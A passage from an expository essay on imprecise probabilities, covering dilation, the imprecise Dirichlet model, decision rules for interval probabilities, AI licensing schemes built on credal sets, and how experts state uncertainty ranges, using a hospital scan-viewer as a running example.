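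Both coins land heads with probability 0.5x and both land tails with probability 0.5(1 − x), so they match with probability 0.5 whatever x is. The probability that the fair coin landed heads, given that they match, is therefore 0.5x / 0.5, or x. The interval for the fair coin widens from the single value 0.5 to [0, 1]. An announcement that the coins differed would make the probability 1 − x, which has the same range.

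This looks absurd, since we seem to learn nothing about the fair coin from the announcement. White's objection also uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, roughly that people who know what they will rationally believe tomorrow should believe it today. We know before the announcement that our interval will be 0 to 1, so the principle seems to require that interval for a coin we know to be fair. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account of intervals is inconsistent with the principle. In Topey's view, defenders of the account must either give a good reason to reject the principle or accept that the rational belief in White's case is a single number.

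Dilation also faces a practical objection. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that it conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose the hospital installs the viewer only if the lower probability that the specification is right is at least 0.8. It would install the viewer today, at 0.9, but refuse after either answer from the reviewer, so by its own standard it should avoid asking.

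### Why the wider interval may be right

Bradley cites several philosophers who think dilation is the correct response to the evidence, mainly because the announcement is relevant to the fair coin. If we knew the mystery coin favoured heads, learning that the two matched would be good evidence that the fair coin landed heads. We don't know which side the mystery coin favours, so we don't know what the announcement implies. Anyone who insists that the probability stay at 0.5 is in effect claiming that x is 0.5. Likewise, if the hospital ignored the reviewer and stayed at 0.9, it would be treating r as exactly 0.5, which nothing in its evidence supports.

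This also weakens the argument from the Reflection Principle. After "same" the probability is x, and after "different" it is 1 − x, so the two later beliefs have the same interval but connect the coins in opposite ways. Before the announcement, we know what interval we will have, but not which of the two beliefs we will hold.

In contraction, the opposite of dilation, the interval narrows whatever we learn. This is at least as strange as dilation. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) ask why, if any evidence would rule out the same values, we could not have ruled them out beforehand.

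Conditioning each distribution in the set can't cause contraction when there are finitely many possible answers. Take the distribution with the lowest starting probability. That probability is a weighted average of the distribution's probabilities after each answer, so they can't all be higher. The lower bound therefore can't rise after every answer, and by the same argument the upper bound can't fall after every answer. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives further conditions under which conditioning can't cause contraction, and studies other updating rules that can.

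The reply is convincing in the hospital case, because a reviewer that may be wrong more often than right gives little reassurance, and an interval that stayed at 0.9 would not show this. Bradley adds that dilation is less troubling in model validation, because validators want to see the results for every way the variables might be related.

### Why a vacuous interval stays vacuous

Now suppose the hospital knows that the reviewer's accuracy is 0.8 but knows nothing about the specification, so the probability that the specification is right could be anything from 0 to 1. The update is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the specification is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. An answer of "right" from the reviewer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A starting probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8, but 0.01 becomes only 0.039, and one in a million becomes about four in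 a million.

When the interval runs from 0 to 1, the odds run from 0 to infinity, so a reviewer's answer of "right" that multiplies the odds by 4 leaves the range unchanged. Ten independent reviewers who all answered "right" would multiply the odds by about a million, but that would raise a starting probability of one in a trillion to only about one in a million. The interval stays at 0 to 1 unless somebody finds evidence that is impossible under one of the two hypotheses, such as a required scan that the specification clearly excludes. Gong and Meng prove in general that conditioning each probability in the set can't narrow a vacuous interval.

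Dempster's rule does narrow the interval. If we start with no belief about the specification and the reviewer's accuracy is 0.8, the rule gives a probability of exactly 0.8 that the specification is right after the reviewer says "right", and exactly 0.2 after "wrong". These are the reviewer's accuracy and its complement, and they don't depend on how common correct specifications are. If only 1% of comparable specifications were right, the correct probability after "right" would be 0.039.

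The same failure to learn, which philosophers call belief inertia, affects estimates of rates. Bradley describes a mystery coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. With a vacuous starting belief, the probability of heads on the next toss can still be anything strictly between 0 and 1, because the set includes priors so concentrated near 0 or near 1 that ten tosses barely change them. For the viewer, the set might include a prior equivalent to having seen a million failures. After 1,000 successes, that prior would still give a 0.999 probability of failure on the next scan.

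### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Learning becomes possible if we limit how strongly any prior can resist the data. In 1996 Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which does this with a single number, s. Each prior in the set works like a record of s imaginary demands, a share t of which were failures. The value of s is the same for every prior, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. After n real demands with a failures,

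P(failure on the next demand) = (a + st) / (n + s)

Before any data, the expected probability of failure is t, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the interval is vacuous. After a failures in n trials, the lower probability is a/(n + s) and the upper probability is (a + s)/(n + s), where s is the weight given to the prior. If there were no failures, the interval is 0 to s/(n + s). With s = 2 and n = 1,000, the upper end is 2/1,002, or about 0.002.

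| Record | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 | 0 to 0.500 |
| 1,000 successes | 0 to 0.0010 | 0 to 0.0020 | 0 to 0.0099 |
| 999 successes and 1 failure | 0.0010 to 0.0020 | 0.0010 to 0.0030 | 0.0010 to 0.0109 |

Here, a single failure has little lasting effect on the lower probability of success, whereas in conservative inference from fault-freeness alone it can keep that probability at 0.

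The answer depends heavily on s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, shows that adding s extreme observations to the record gives the bounds on the probability that the next demand fails. The added observations are all failures for the upper bound and all successes for the lower one. If s is close to 0, the model learns too quickly, and one success makes the next success look almost certain. If s has no limit, the model never learns. People usually choose 1 or 2, but nothing about the viewer justifies either number. Halving s roughly halves the upper bound.

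The model also restricts the failure rate before any data, although its first interval for the next demand is vacuous. With s = 2, the upper probability that the failure rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is only 0.2 before any data. Someone who knew nothing about the failure rate would have no reason to set that limit.

Walley wanted conclusions that don't depend on how people sort the outcomes into categories. In his standard example, six marbles drawn from a bag are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A software example by Lee reproduces Walley's result for s = 2, which is a probability between 0.125 and 0.375 that the next marble is red. A uniform prior gives 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "other", but 0.22 if they are red, green and blue.

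After 1,000 successful scans, a uniform prior gives a failure probability of about 0.001 if the engineers count failure as one category, and about 0.01 if they list ten kinds of failure. Walley's model gives an interval of 0 to 0.002 in both cases.

However, the model does not use the proof. After the same 1,000 successes, the assessor who was 90% sure of fault-freeness and 99% sure of a failure rate of at most 0.0005 had an upper bound of about 0.00003. The difference grows over longer periods. With s = 2, the lower probability that the viewer survives another 1,000 scans is only about 0.25, compared with 0.974 for an assessor who gives fault-freeness a probability of 0.9. The model suits a system when we know only its record. It also assumes, as Bernard points out, that past and future observations are random samples from the same population, so the bound is of little use for scans from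 a new scanner.

### Dropping priors that predicted badly

Another approach starts with the vacuous set but discards the distributions under which the evidence was unlikely. Suppose we keep only those that gave the reviewer's answer at least half the probability that the most favourable distribution gave it. If the hospital knows nothing about the specification and a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.8 answers "right", we keep only starting probabilities of at least 1/3 that the specification is right. The interval narrows from [0, 1] to about [0.67, 1].

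This is a lot to conclude from one answer. If 95% of comparable specifications are wrong, the correct probability is about 0.17, far outside the new interval. The threshold of one half is also arbitrary, and a stricter or looser one would give a different result.

The rule can also hide a warning. Suppose the reviewer whose accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.9 rejects a specification that the hospital had given a 0.9 probability of being right. A good reviewer would rarely do this, so the rule discards every accuracy above about 0.66. The interval becomes 0.82 to 0.97, whereas conditioning every member of the set gave 0.50 to 0.97. The hospital ends up fairly confident in the specification because it has decided that the reviewer is probably bad. The rule changes nothing in White's case, because every distribution in the set gives "same" a probability of 0.5 and so none is discarded.

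*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) keeps all the probabilities but adds degrees of confidence in them. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels of this model, but the confidences at the highest level imply ordinary probabilities that effectively don't dilate. This result depends partly on a conjecture. A simple related approach treats every accuracy from 0.2 to 0.9 as equally likely, which gives 0.92 after "right" and 0.88 after "wrong". These numbers look sensible, but they rely on another uniform distribution that the evidence doesn't support.

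### Which doubts produce data

Data on crashes are plentiful because the computer can log each one and a busy hospital opens thousands of scans, so a bound such as s/(n + s) falls quickly. For the proof tool, engineers can feed false statements to the kernel and count how many it accepts, and other people's proofs test the same kernel every day.

Engineers can collect data on model error when they can run the real system beside its mathematical description and compare the two. No memory errors occurred in the verified part of the zlib code during its 105 million runs. With s = 2, the upper probability of such an error on the next run is about 2 in 100 million. This figure applies only to inputs like those the testing tools generated, on the machine that ran the tests.

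Specification error produces hardly any data in ordinary use, because a mirrored scan looks like a success. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) applies Walley's model to unreliable records by separating the true outcome from the recorded one. If any outcome can be recorded as any other, however rarely, the interval stays at 0 to 1 after any number of records. For the viewer, the upper probability of failure drops below 1 only if staff never record a failure as a success. Otherwise the set contains priors that put almost all their probability on the viewer always failing, and under those priors each recorded success was probably a missed failure.

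The theorem is less damaging than it sounds if staff miss failures only occasionally. If they miss one failure in 100, independently each time, a viewer that always failed would produce a record of 1,000 successes with a probability of 1 in 10^2,000. A prior can spoil the bound only if it gives success on the first scan a probability of less than about 1 in 10^1,990. Leaving out such priors brings the upper bound back to about 0.002, and engineers seem unlikely to object. Piatti and colleagues have a similar example with 35 records, where one record in five is mistaken. The upper bound there seems to be about 0.34, rising to 1 only for priors within 0.00001 of the extreme.

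Mirrored scans are different. If staff miss every one, no record, however long, counts against a viewer that always mirrors scans.

The hospital's own specification is also either right or wrong, so there is no run of successes to count. The evidence has to come from people or programs that examine it, and its strength depends on how reliable they are. Audits of other specifications can show how common errors are. If an audit found that 12 of 50 specifications were wrong, Walley's model with s = 2 gives a probability of 0.23 to 0.27 that the next comparable specification is wrong, provided that the auditors missed nothing. If they may have missed errors but never reported false ones, the lower end is still at least 0.23. The upper end depends on how many they missed. If they found only half, the true share of wrong specifications would be about 0.48.

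The hospital can estimate that share of missed errors by planting known errors among the specifications and counting how many the auditors miss. But engineers can only plant errors they have already thought of, so auditors may find these more easily than the real ones.

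## How is a decision made from an interval?

The hospital may still have a wide interval after audits and reviews, when it has to decide whether to install the viewer. If it had a precise probability, it would normally choose the option with the highest expected value. But each distribution in a credal set can give an option a different expected value, so each option has a range of expected values and the hospital needs a rule for comparing ranges.

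Suppose that installing the viewer is worth 1 if the proof tool, the specification and the model are all right, and −9 if anything is wrong, while refusing it is worth 0. If p is the probability that something is wrong, the expected value of installing is

1 × (1 − p) − 9 × p = 1 − 10p

Installing is therefore better than refusing when p is below 0.1. Without any assumption about how they depend on each other, the engineer's three doubts gave an interval of 0.010 to 0.151 for p, so the value of installing lies between 0.90 and −0.51. Someone who uses the midpoint of 0.081 gets a value of 0.19 and installs the viewer.

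### Four rules for a credal set

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules:

- The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest.
- E-admissibility allows an option if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected value of all the options.
- Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
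- Interval dominance rules out an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

Under the worst-case rule, the hospital compares −0.51 with 0 and refuses the viewer. E-admissibility allows both options, because installing is better if p is 0.05 and refusing is better if p is 0.12, and the interval contains both values. Maximality gives the same result as E-admissibility, as it always does when there are only two options. Interval dominance also allows both, since 0 lies inside the range from −0.51 to 0.90.

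The rules differ more when there are more options. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and there are six bets to choose from. This table gives each bet's payoffs, its range of expected values, and the rules that allow it.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
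| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Worst-case rule, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance keeps bet 6 because its range overlaps all the others. But bet 1 has a higher expected value than bet 6 for every probability of heads up to 0.70, so maximality rules bet 6 out. Comparing ranges misses this because it ignores that both bets depend on the same coin. Interval dominance is faster, needing 200 calculations for 100 options while maximality needs 9,900, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

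The worst-case rule picks bet 5, which is not E-admissible. Bet 2 is better than bet 5 if the probability of heads is below about 0.41, and bet 3 is better if it is above 0.35, so bet 5 is never the best choice. Choosing bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected value of 2.40 however the coin lands. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. The worst-case rule would also choose this mixture over bet 5 for someone willing to pick a bet at random.

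Under the three permissive rules, narrowing the credal set may remove options but never adds any. The worst-case rule usually selects a single option, even if the interval is vacuous. With a vacuous interval, it compares the worst outcome of each option, so a hospital that knew nothing about the viewer would compare −9 with 0 and refuse the viewer. A permissive rule would allow either choice, and the hospital would need some other reason to decide.

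The worst-case rule protects against errors in the probability but not against bad outcomes. If the hospital knew that p was 0.05, it would install the viewer and accept a 1 in 20 chance of losing 9. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combine the rule with conditional value-at-risk, roughly the average of the worst losses. Their method gives each new case a credal set, which is wider when few training examples resemble the case. It then chooses the prediction that minimises this average under the least favourable distribution in the set. They report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in their tests and gave up little average performance.

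### Which doubt to reduce

Under the worst-case rule, the sum of the three upper doubts, 0.151, has to fall below 0.1 before the hospital installs the viewer.

| Improvement | Upper probability that something is wrong | Lowest value of installing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | −0.51 |
| No doubt left about the proof tool | 0.150 | −0.50 |
| No doubt left about the specification | 0.101 | −0.01 |
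| Model error cut from 0.10 to 0.04 | 0.091 | 0.09 |

Even a perfect review of the specification would not be enough on its own. If tests on real hospital machines cut the upper limit for model error to 0.04, installing would be better than refusing under every distribution in the set, and all four rules would agree. The midpoint estimate of 0.081 already favours installing, so it gives no guidance on what to test or review next. An engineer with a complete distribution over p could calculate how likely more tests are to change the decision, but would have to defend the shape of that distribution.

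The interval doesn't show how likely the tests are to succeed. The tests might reveal a fault and raise the lower limit for model error above 0.10, and then refusing would be better under every distribution. The worst-case rule can also discourage testing. If the hospital has no lower limit above 0 on the chance of success, the worst case is that the tests fail and the money is wasted, so under the rule it should not pay for them. If it is sure that the chance is at least 0.5, it should pay up to 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.045.

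All these figures treat every error as harmful, which is too pessimistic if many errors only cause a restart. Suppose the hospital can show that, when something is wrong, the probability of harm is at most 0.6. The upper probability of harm is then 0.6 × 0.151, or about 0.091, which has the same effect on the decision as the extra tests of the model. It may be cheaper to study what happens to patients after each kind of error than to make the errors rarer. The calculation also leaves out harm that can occur when the tool, specification and model are all correct, for example because a screen is broken.

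The hospital could also look for a better option, such as having a radiographer compare every picture with the original scan. Suppose this check lowers the viewer's gain to 0.4 if nothing is wrong and its loss to 1.6 if something is. The expected value is then 0.4 − 2p, which is between 0.098 and 0.38. This is better than refusing under every distribution, so all four rules eliminate refusal, and the worst-case rule selects the viewer with the check. A trial on a fifth of the scans would reduce the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so its lowest expected value would still be negative, at −0.10, unless the hospital counts what it would learn.

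### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for deciding with intervals is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. The person knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, and learns nothing about H in between.

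For someone with a precise probability p for H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4, so this person always takes at least one. For someone with an interval of 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. E-admissibility makes each bet optional, so this person may refuse both. Applying the worst-case rule to each bet separately means refusing both. Elga considers it irrational to turn down the certain $5 that the two bets give together, though he admits that he has no further argument for that premise.

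He considers several ways to forbid refusing both bets and rejects them all:

- People could bet as if the midpoint of their interval were their probability. But this would put an exact price on every bet, when the point of an interval was that the evidence is too unspecific for exact numbers.
- People's intervals could narrow to match their choices. But then putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident that it will rain.
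- People could follow a plan, or judge whole sequences of bets together. But then someone who has refused bet A must take bet B, while someone offered only bet B may refuse it, although the consequences are the same for both.

### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. He thought a rational person could use different distributions for two separate decisions.

Several philosophers, including Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) and Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*), reply that the worst-case rule gives the right answer if people look ahead. Someone who has taken bet A will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee 5, while A alone has a lowest value of −5. Someone who has refused bet A will also refuse bet B, because refusing gives 0, while B alone has a lowest value of −7.5. The first decision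 is therefore a choice between a guaranteed 5 and 0, so the rule requires taking both bets.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes his argument in this way. He objects instead that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a problem that also arises with dilation. Looking ahead doesn't protect E-admissibility from the argument, because E-admissibility allows either choice on bet B, and people can't work out in advance which one they will make.

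Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people can predict their own choices even under the worst-case rule. Someone with an interval of 0.1 to 0.8 might or might not pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if H is true, and would decide on a whim. She argues that this instability is typical of people with imprecise probabilities, so it is a mistake to defend them by assuming that their betting is stable and predictable. This is a good objection to the worst-case rule as an account of how individuals think, but it matters less for a hospital with a written policy, since staff can look up the rule and the recorded interval before they make the first decision.

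Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud each propose a different rule that forbids refusing both bets. All three rules reject sequences of choices that no single distribution in the set supports. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) shows that this is a problem in another case. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. All three rules therefore forbid this pair of preferences when the choices are made one after the other.

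The worst-case rule requires these preferences, because the lowest expected values of the four bets are 1/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3. A preference for known odds is one of the main reasons for using intervals, and a hospital shows a similar preference when it favors the viewer with the long review record. Defenders of the three rules could call the preference irrational, but that would weaken their own case for intervals.

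The problem in Elga's bets can also arise in organisations that divide up their decisions. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the hospital 10 if anything is wrong with the viewer, for a premium of 0.8. The policy is worth 10p − 0.8, which could be as low as −0.70, so a finance department that uses the worst-case rule refuses it. The IT department, using the same rule, refuses the viewer because its value could be −0.51. Together, the viewer and the policy are worth 0.2 whatever p is. The hospital should apply the worst-case rule to the whole package, because separate departments can turn down a guaranteed gain even when each applies the rule correctly.

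### Pass-or-fail thresholds

Regulators often decide by a threshold, such as a requirement that the probability of harm be below 0.1. The upper end of the interval is the figure to compare with it. If the upper end is below the threshold, the system passes under every distribution that the evidence allows. If the lower end is above the threshold, the system fails under all of them. If the threshold lies within the interval, the evidence doesn't determine whether the system passes, and a regulator who expects developers to prove safety will refuse approval. Conservative Bayesian inference reports the least favourable result for the same reason.

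The worst-case rule amounts to comparing the upper end of the interval with a threshold set by the stakes. If a working system gains G and a faulty one loses L, the system is worth installing when p, the probability that it is faulty, is below G / (G + L), which is 1/10 for the hospital.

Requiring the upper end to be below the threshold can also block every system. If the threshold were 0.0005, the 0.001 for the proof tool would fail any system verified with that tool, however good the specification and model were. A doubt with no evidence behind it has an upper end of 1, so a system with such a doubt fails any threshold below 1. If a regulator asks engineers to round every doubt upwards, the total may also be too high for any real system to pass.

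Refusing a new system is only safe if the alternative is safe. Suppose the hospital already uses an unverified viewer with the same stakes, and its probability of harmful error is between 0.05 and 0.25. The value of using that viewer is then between −1.50 and 0.50. The new viewer's worst-case value is −0.51, so it is the better choice under the worst-case rule. A threshold of 0.1 applied only to new systems would reject it and keep the worse viewer in use. A threshold therefore works best when doing nothing is worth about 0, or when the regulator applies the same test to existing systems.

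### Licences for AI providers

AI regulators also have to deal with companies that know more about their systems than the regulator does and can choose whether to apply for approval. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can set terms that attract every company that meets a requirement and no others.

In their model, the regulator can't inspect a system's internals and sees only evidence from its behaviour, such as its errors on test questions. Each company, or provider, has a probability distribution P over this evidence, and the requirement sorts these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones. A provider pays an entry fee C and chooses from a menu of licences. A licence π sets the most that the provider may charge, depending on the evidence, up to a cap R that is larger than C. The regulator wants two conditions to hold:

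Obedience: if P is non-compliant, the expected value of π is at most C for every licence on the menu

Feasibility: if P is compliant, the expected value of π is more than C for at least one licence on the menu

Only compliant providers then expect to earn back the fee, so providers who want to make money will pay it only if they comply. The main theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, which is a credal set. The hospital's credal set represents beliefs about one system, whereas this one contains the behaviour that the regulator wants to keep out.

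Convexity matters because providers can mix systems. A provider with two non-compliant models can choose one at random for each request, and its expected return under any licence is then the weighted average of the two models' returns. If neither model can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. So if the mixture counts as compliant, no menu can admit it while keeping out both models. Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a standard theorem in geometry shows that for every distribution outside the set, there is a licence that pays more under that distribution than under any distribution in the set. The regulator can scale this licence so that non-compliant providers expect at most C.

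Checklists often break the condition. Suppose an AI tool that reads scans must be more than 70% accurate for adults and also for children. One model is 95% accurate for adults and 50% for children, and another has the opposite results, so both fail. A provider that randomly assigns half the scans to each model is 72.5% accurate for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues regard this as a way to get around the rules without improving either model, though patients in each group do get the required accuracy on average.

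The regulator can respond by enlarging the non-compliant set until it is convex, which keeps out every bad provider but also some good ones. In this example, a single model equally accurate for both groups would need more than 85% accuracy instead of 70%. The paper's other suggestion is to replace the requirement with one that already gives a convex set, such as a threshold on a weighted average of the groups' accuracies. But with equal weights and a 70% threshold, the model that is only 50% accurate for children would pass on its own, with an average of 72.5%, so the substitute may let in the systems that the checklist was meant to exclude.

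Regulators can base licences on statistical tests. If a provider pays a fee C to take a test and earns R only if it passes, a non-compliant provider stays out as long as its chance of passing is at most C/R. With a fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250, that is 6%. Tests that are too strict can also keep compliant providers out. In a simulation where C/R was 0.15, very strict tests gave them less than a 15% chance of passing, so none applied.

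Singh and colleagues ran three main experiments:

- A regulator banned three distributions over three outcomes and tested for each one separately. A provider that mixed all three equally got a profitable licence. When the regulator tested against every mixture of the three, the provider could no longer profit.
- Two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds, after training on pictures in which 95% of water birds appeared against water. An ordinary classifier, which tends to rely on the background, never earned back its fee of 15. A classifier trained to do well on the hardest groups reached the cap of 250.
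- A fairness rule required the rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. Providers bet on their own fairness, and the regulator never had to write down the set of unfair distributions. The method kept unfair providers out, but could also deter compliant ones whose gap was close to the limit.

The bird experiment was an easy test, because the regulator built its non-compliant set from an ordinary classifier mixed with random guessing, and the provider it had to keep out was also an ordinary classifier. A real regulator wouldn't have the non-compliant system in advance. In the fairness experiment, the regulator measured how often paired predictions for the two groups differed, which overstates the gap between their rates. With independent predictions, a provider whose true gap is 0.55 would score about 0.62, so it would stay out even though it complies.

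The theory assumes that providers maximise expected profit and act alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may avoid risk, make mistakes or coordinate, and that entry costs may favour large companies. They also warn that a badly chosen non-compliant set could make weak standards seem legitimate. Specification errors cause the same problem here as in a proof. If the evidence doesn't record whether a scan is mirrored, a viewer that mirrors scans produces the same evidence as one that doesn't, and no licence can distinguish them.

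## Do people state and use ranges better than numbers or ratings?

Every rule for deciding with an interval needs someone to supply the interval, and for the hospital's specification an engineer must judge it. Psychologists have studied how well people do this by asking them for a range around an unknown quantity and their confidence in it, then checking how often the range contains the true value. People usually make their ranges too narrow. Other experiments test how readers interpret a range or a phrase such as "unlikely".

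### Stated ranges are usually too narrow

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight by giving a low and a high value that they were, for example, 80% sure enclosed the answer. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that. This was partly because people set the widths inconsistently, but mainly because the ranges were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. People choosing between two possible answers were much less overconfident.

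In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether knowing a subject helps people state ranges. They gave 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at a Californian university. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. Everyone gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, and the instructions told them to expect about four of the 40 ranges to miss.

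On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students enrolled, the experts' ranges contained it 43% of the time and the novices' 36%. The experts knew more, and their ranges were centred closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, which cancelled most of the advantage. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict these results, the students expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time. A hospital that relies on an engineer's range because the engineer is an expert could also be overestimating how often such ranges contain the truth.

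Expertise made more difference in forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave ranges that they were 75% sure would contain the true values of four outcomes. Well-calibrated ranges would capture three of the four on average, but the experts' ranges captured 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5.

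Unlike these ranges, an interval probability has no confidence level. Nobody can look up the true probability that one specification is wrong, but the engineer's range of 0.005 to 0.05 rests on a belief about how many comparable specifications are wrong, which an audit can check. If the engineer's ranges were too narrow by as much as the worst ones in Soll and Klayman's work, they would need to be 2.5 times as wide. Widening all three around their centres raises the upper limit on the total doubt from 0.151 to 0.253. The viewer with a radiographer's check, which beat refusal under every distribution in the original ranges, would then have a lowest value of −0.11, so the worst-case rule would reject it.

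This means that readers shouldn't treat the upper end of an unaided expert's range as a safe bound, but it isn't a reason to prefer a single number, which has no width.

### Better ways to ask

Multiplying the width of everyone's ranges by 2.5 would be a crude fix, because some people already give good ranges. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which professional auditors, after detailed training, gave 98% ranges that contained the truth 93% of the time. The psychologist Jon Baron, in a letter quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks no mathematical correction will work consistently, but that changing how people approach the question might help a lot.

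An interviewer can ask for the two ends of an 80% range separately, first for a number that the truth has only a 10% chance of being below, and then for one that it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. In an experiment that Mandelkern and a co-author discuss in a forum post, ranges made this way contained the truth 57% of the time, compared with 39% for ranges people gave in one go.

Another change is to let people choose their own level of confidence. They state a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, then say how sure they are that the range contains the truth. *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, cites a test of this four-step method in which ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. Letting people choose seems sensible, since the level of confidence they are asked for may have little effect on the range they give. *Dimensions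 of uncertainty communication*, a review, describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for the time a task would take whether researchers asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence.

| How the question was asked | Confidence claimed | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high value together, experts on percentage questions | 90% | 44% |
| Low and high value together, COVID-19 experts | 75% | 46% |
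| Low and high value together, general experiment | 80% | 39% |
| Each end separately, same general experiment | 80% | 57% |
| Four steps | 80% | 68% |

The people and questions differ between most rows, so only the third and fourth rows make a direct comparison.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses the four-step question in a group procedure. Experts answer privately, discuss their answers, and then revise them privately before somebody averages the results. During the discussion, two engineers may discover that they understood "wrong specification" differently. The 68% comes from the four-step question alone, so it doesn't include any effect of discussion.

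Haran's dissertation describes SPIES, a method in which people estimate the probability of each of a set of bins covering all the possible values. This reduces the bias and sometimes removes it. For example, the hospital could ask its engineer how many of the team's last 200 specifications an audit would find wrong. Suppose the engineer gives a probability of 0.75 to ten or fewer, 0.15 to between 11 and 20, and 0.10 to more than 20. The engineer would then have only 75% confidence in an upper end of 0.05, or ten in 200. The engineer might not have noticed this without assigning probabilities to the last two bins.

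People also judge ranges better than they produce them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper that models such judgements, lists as an established finding that people are well calibrated when they rate how likely a given range is to contain the truth. A colleague could therefore propose several upper ends for the specification's range, and the engineer could rate their confidence in each.

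### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's method, often called the Classical Model, measures how well each expert judges uncertainty before using their answers. Experts give a median and a range for questions in their field whose answers the analyst will know. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy, which is how well the true answers fit the stated distributions, and on how narrow the distributions are. Experts with better scores get more weight in the combined answer to the real question.

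Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weighting did better in all but one study when tested on the questions used to set the weights. On questions held back from the weighting, it was less statistically accurate than equal weighting, but it still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies accuracy by narrowness. Performance weighting therefore gives a more informative range, but a regulator who mainly wants the upper end to be safe might reasonably prefer equal weights.

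The way the analyst combines the answers also matters. Suppose one engineer puts the share of wrong specifications between 0 and 0.02, and another puts it between 0.10 and 0.20. Averaging the endpoints gives 0.05 to 0.11, but both engineers consider most of those values unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both opinions and gives a range from near 0 to nearly 0.20. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) advise against averaging the endpoints. They also found that, for single best estimates, the median of a performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 58% and the median of an equally weighted one by 29%, both measured against the same baseline.

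To use Cooke's method, the hospital would need a set of audited specifications that its engineers haven't seen. An analyst could use the same method to score language models, such as the copies of GPT-4o-mini that Barrett and colleagues used as forecasting experts.

### What the width shows about the expert

Ranges can be too narrow overall and still show who knows more. In McKenzie's percentage questions, the experts gave narrower ranges and were closer to the truth. Lyon tested whether giving more weight to people with narrower ranges improves a group forecast.

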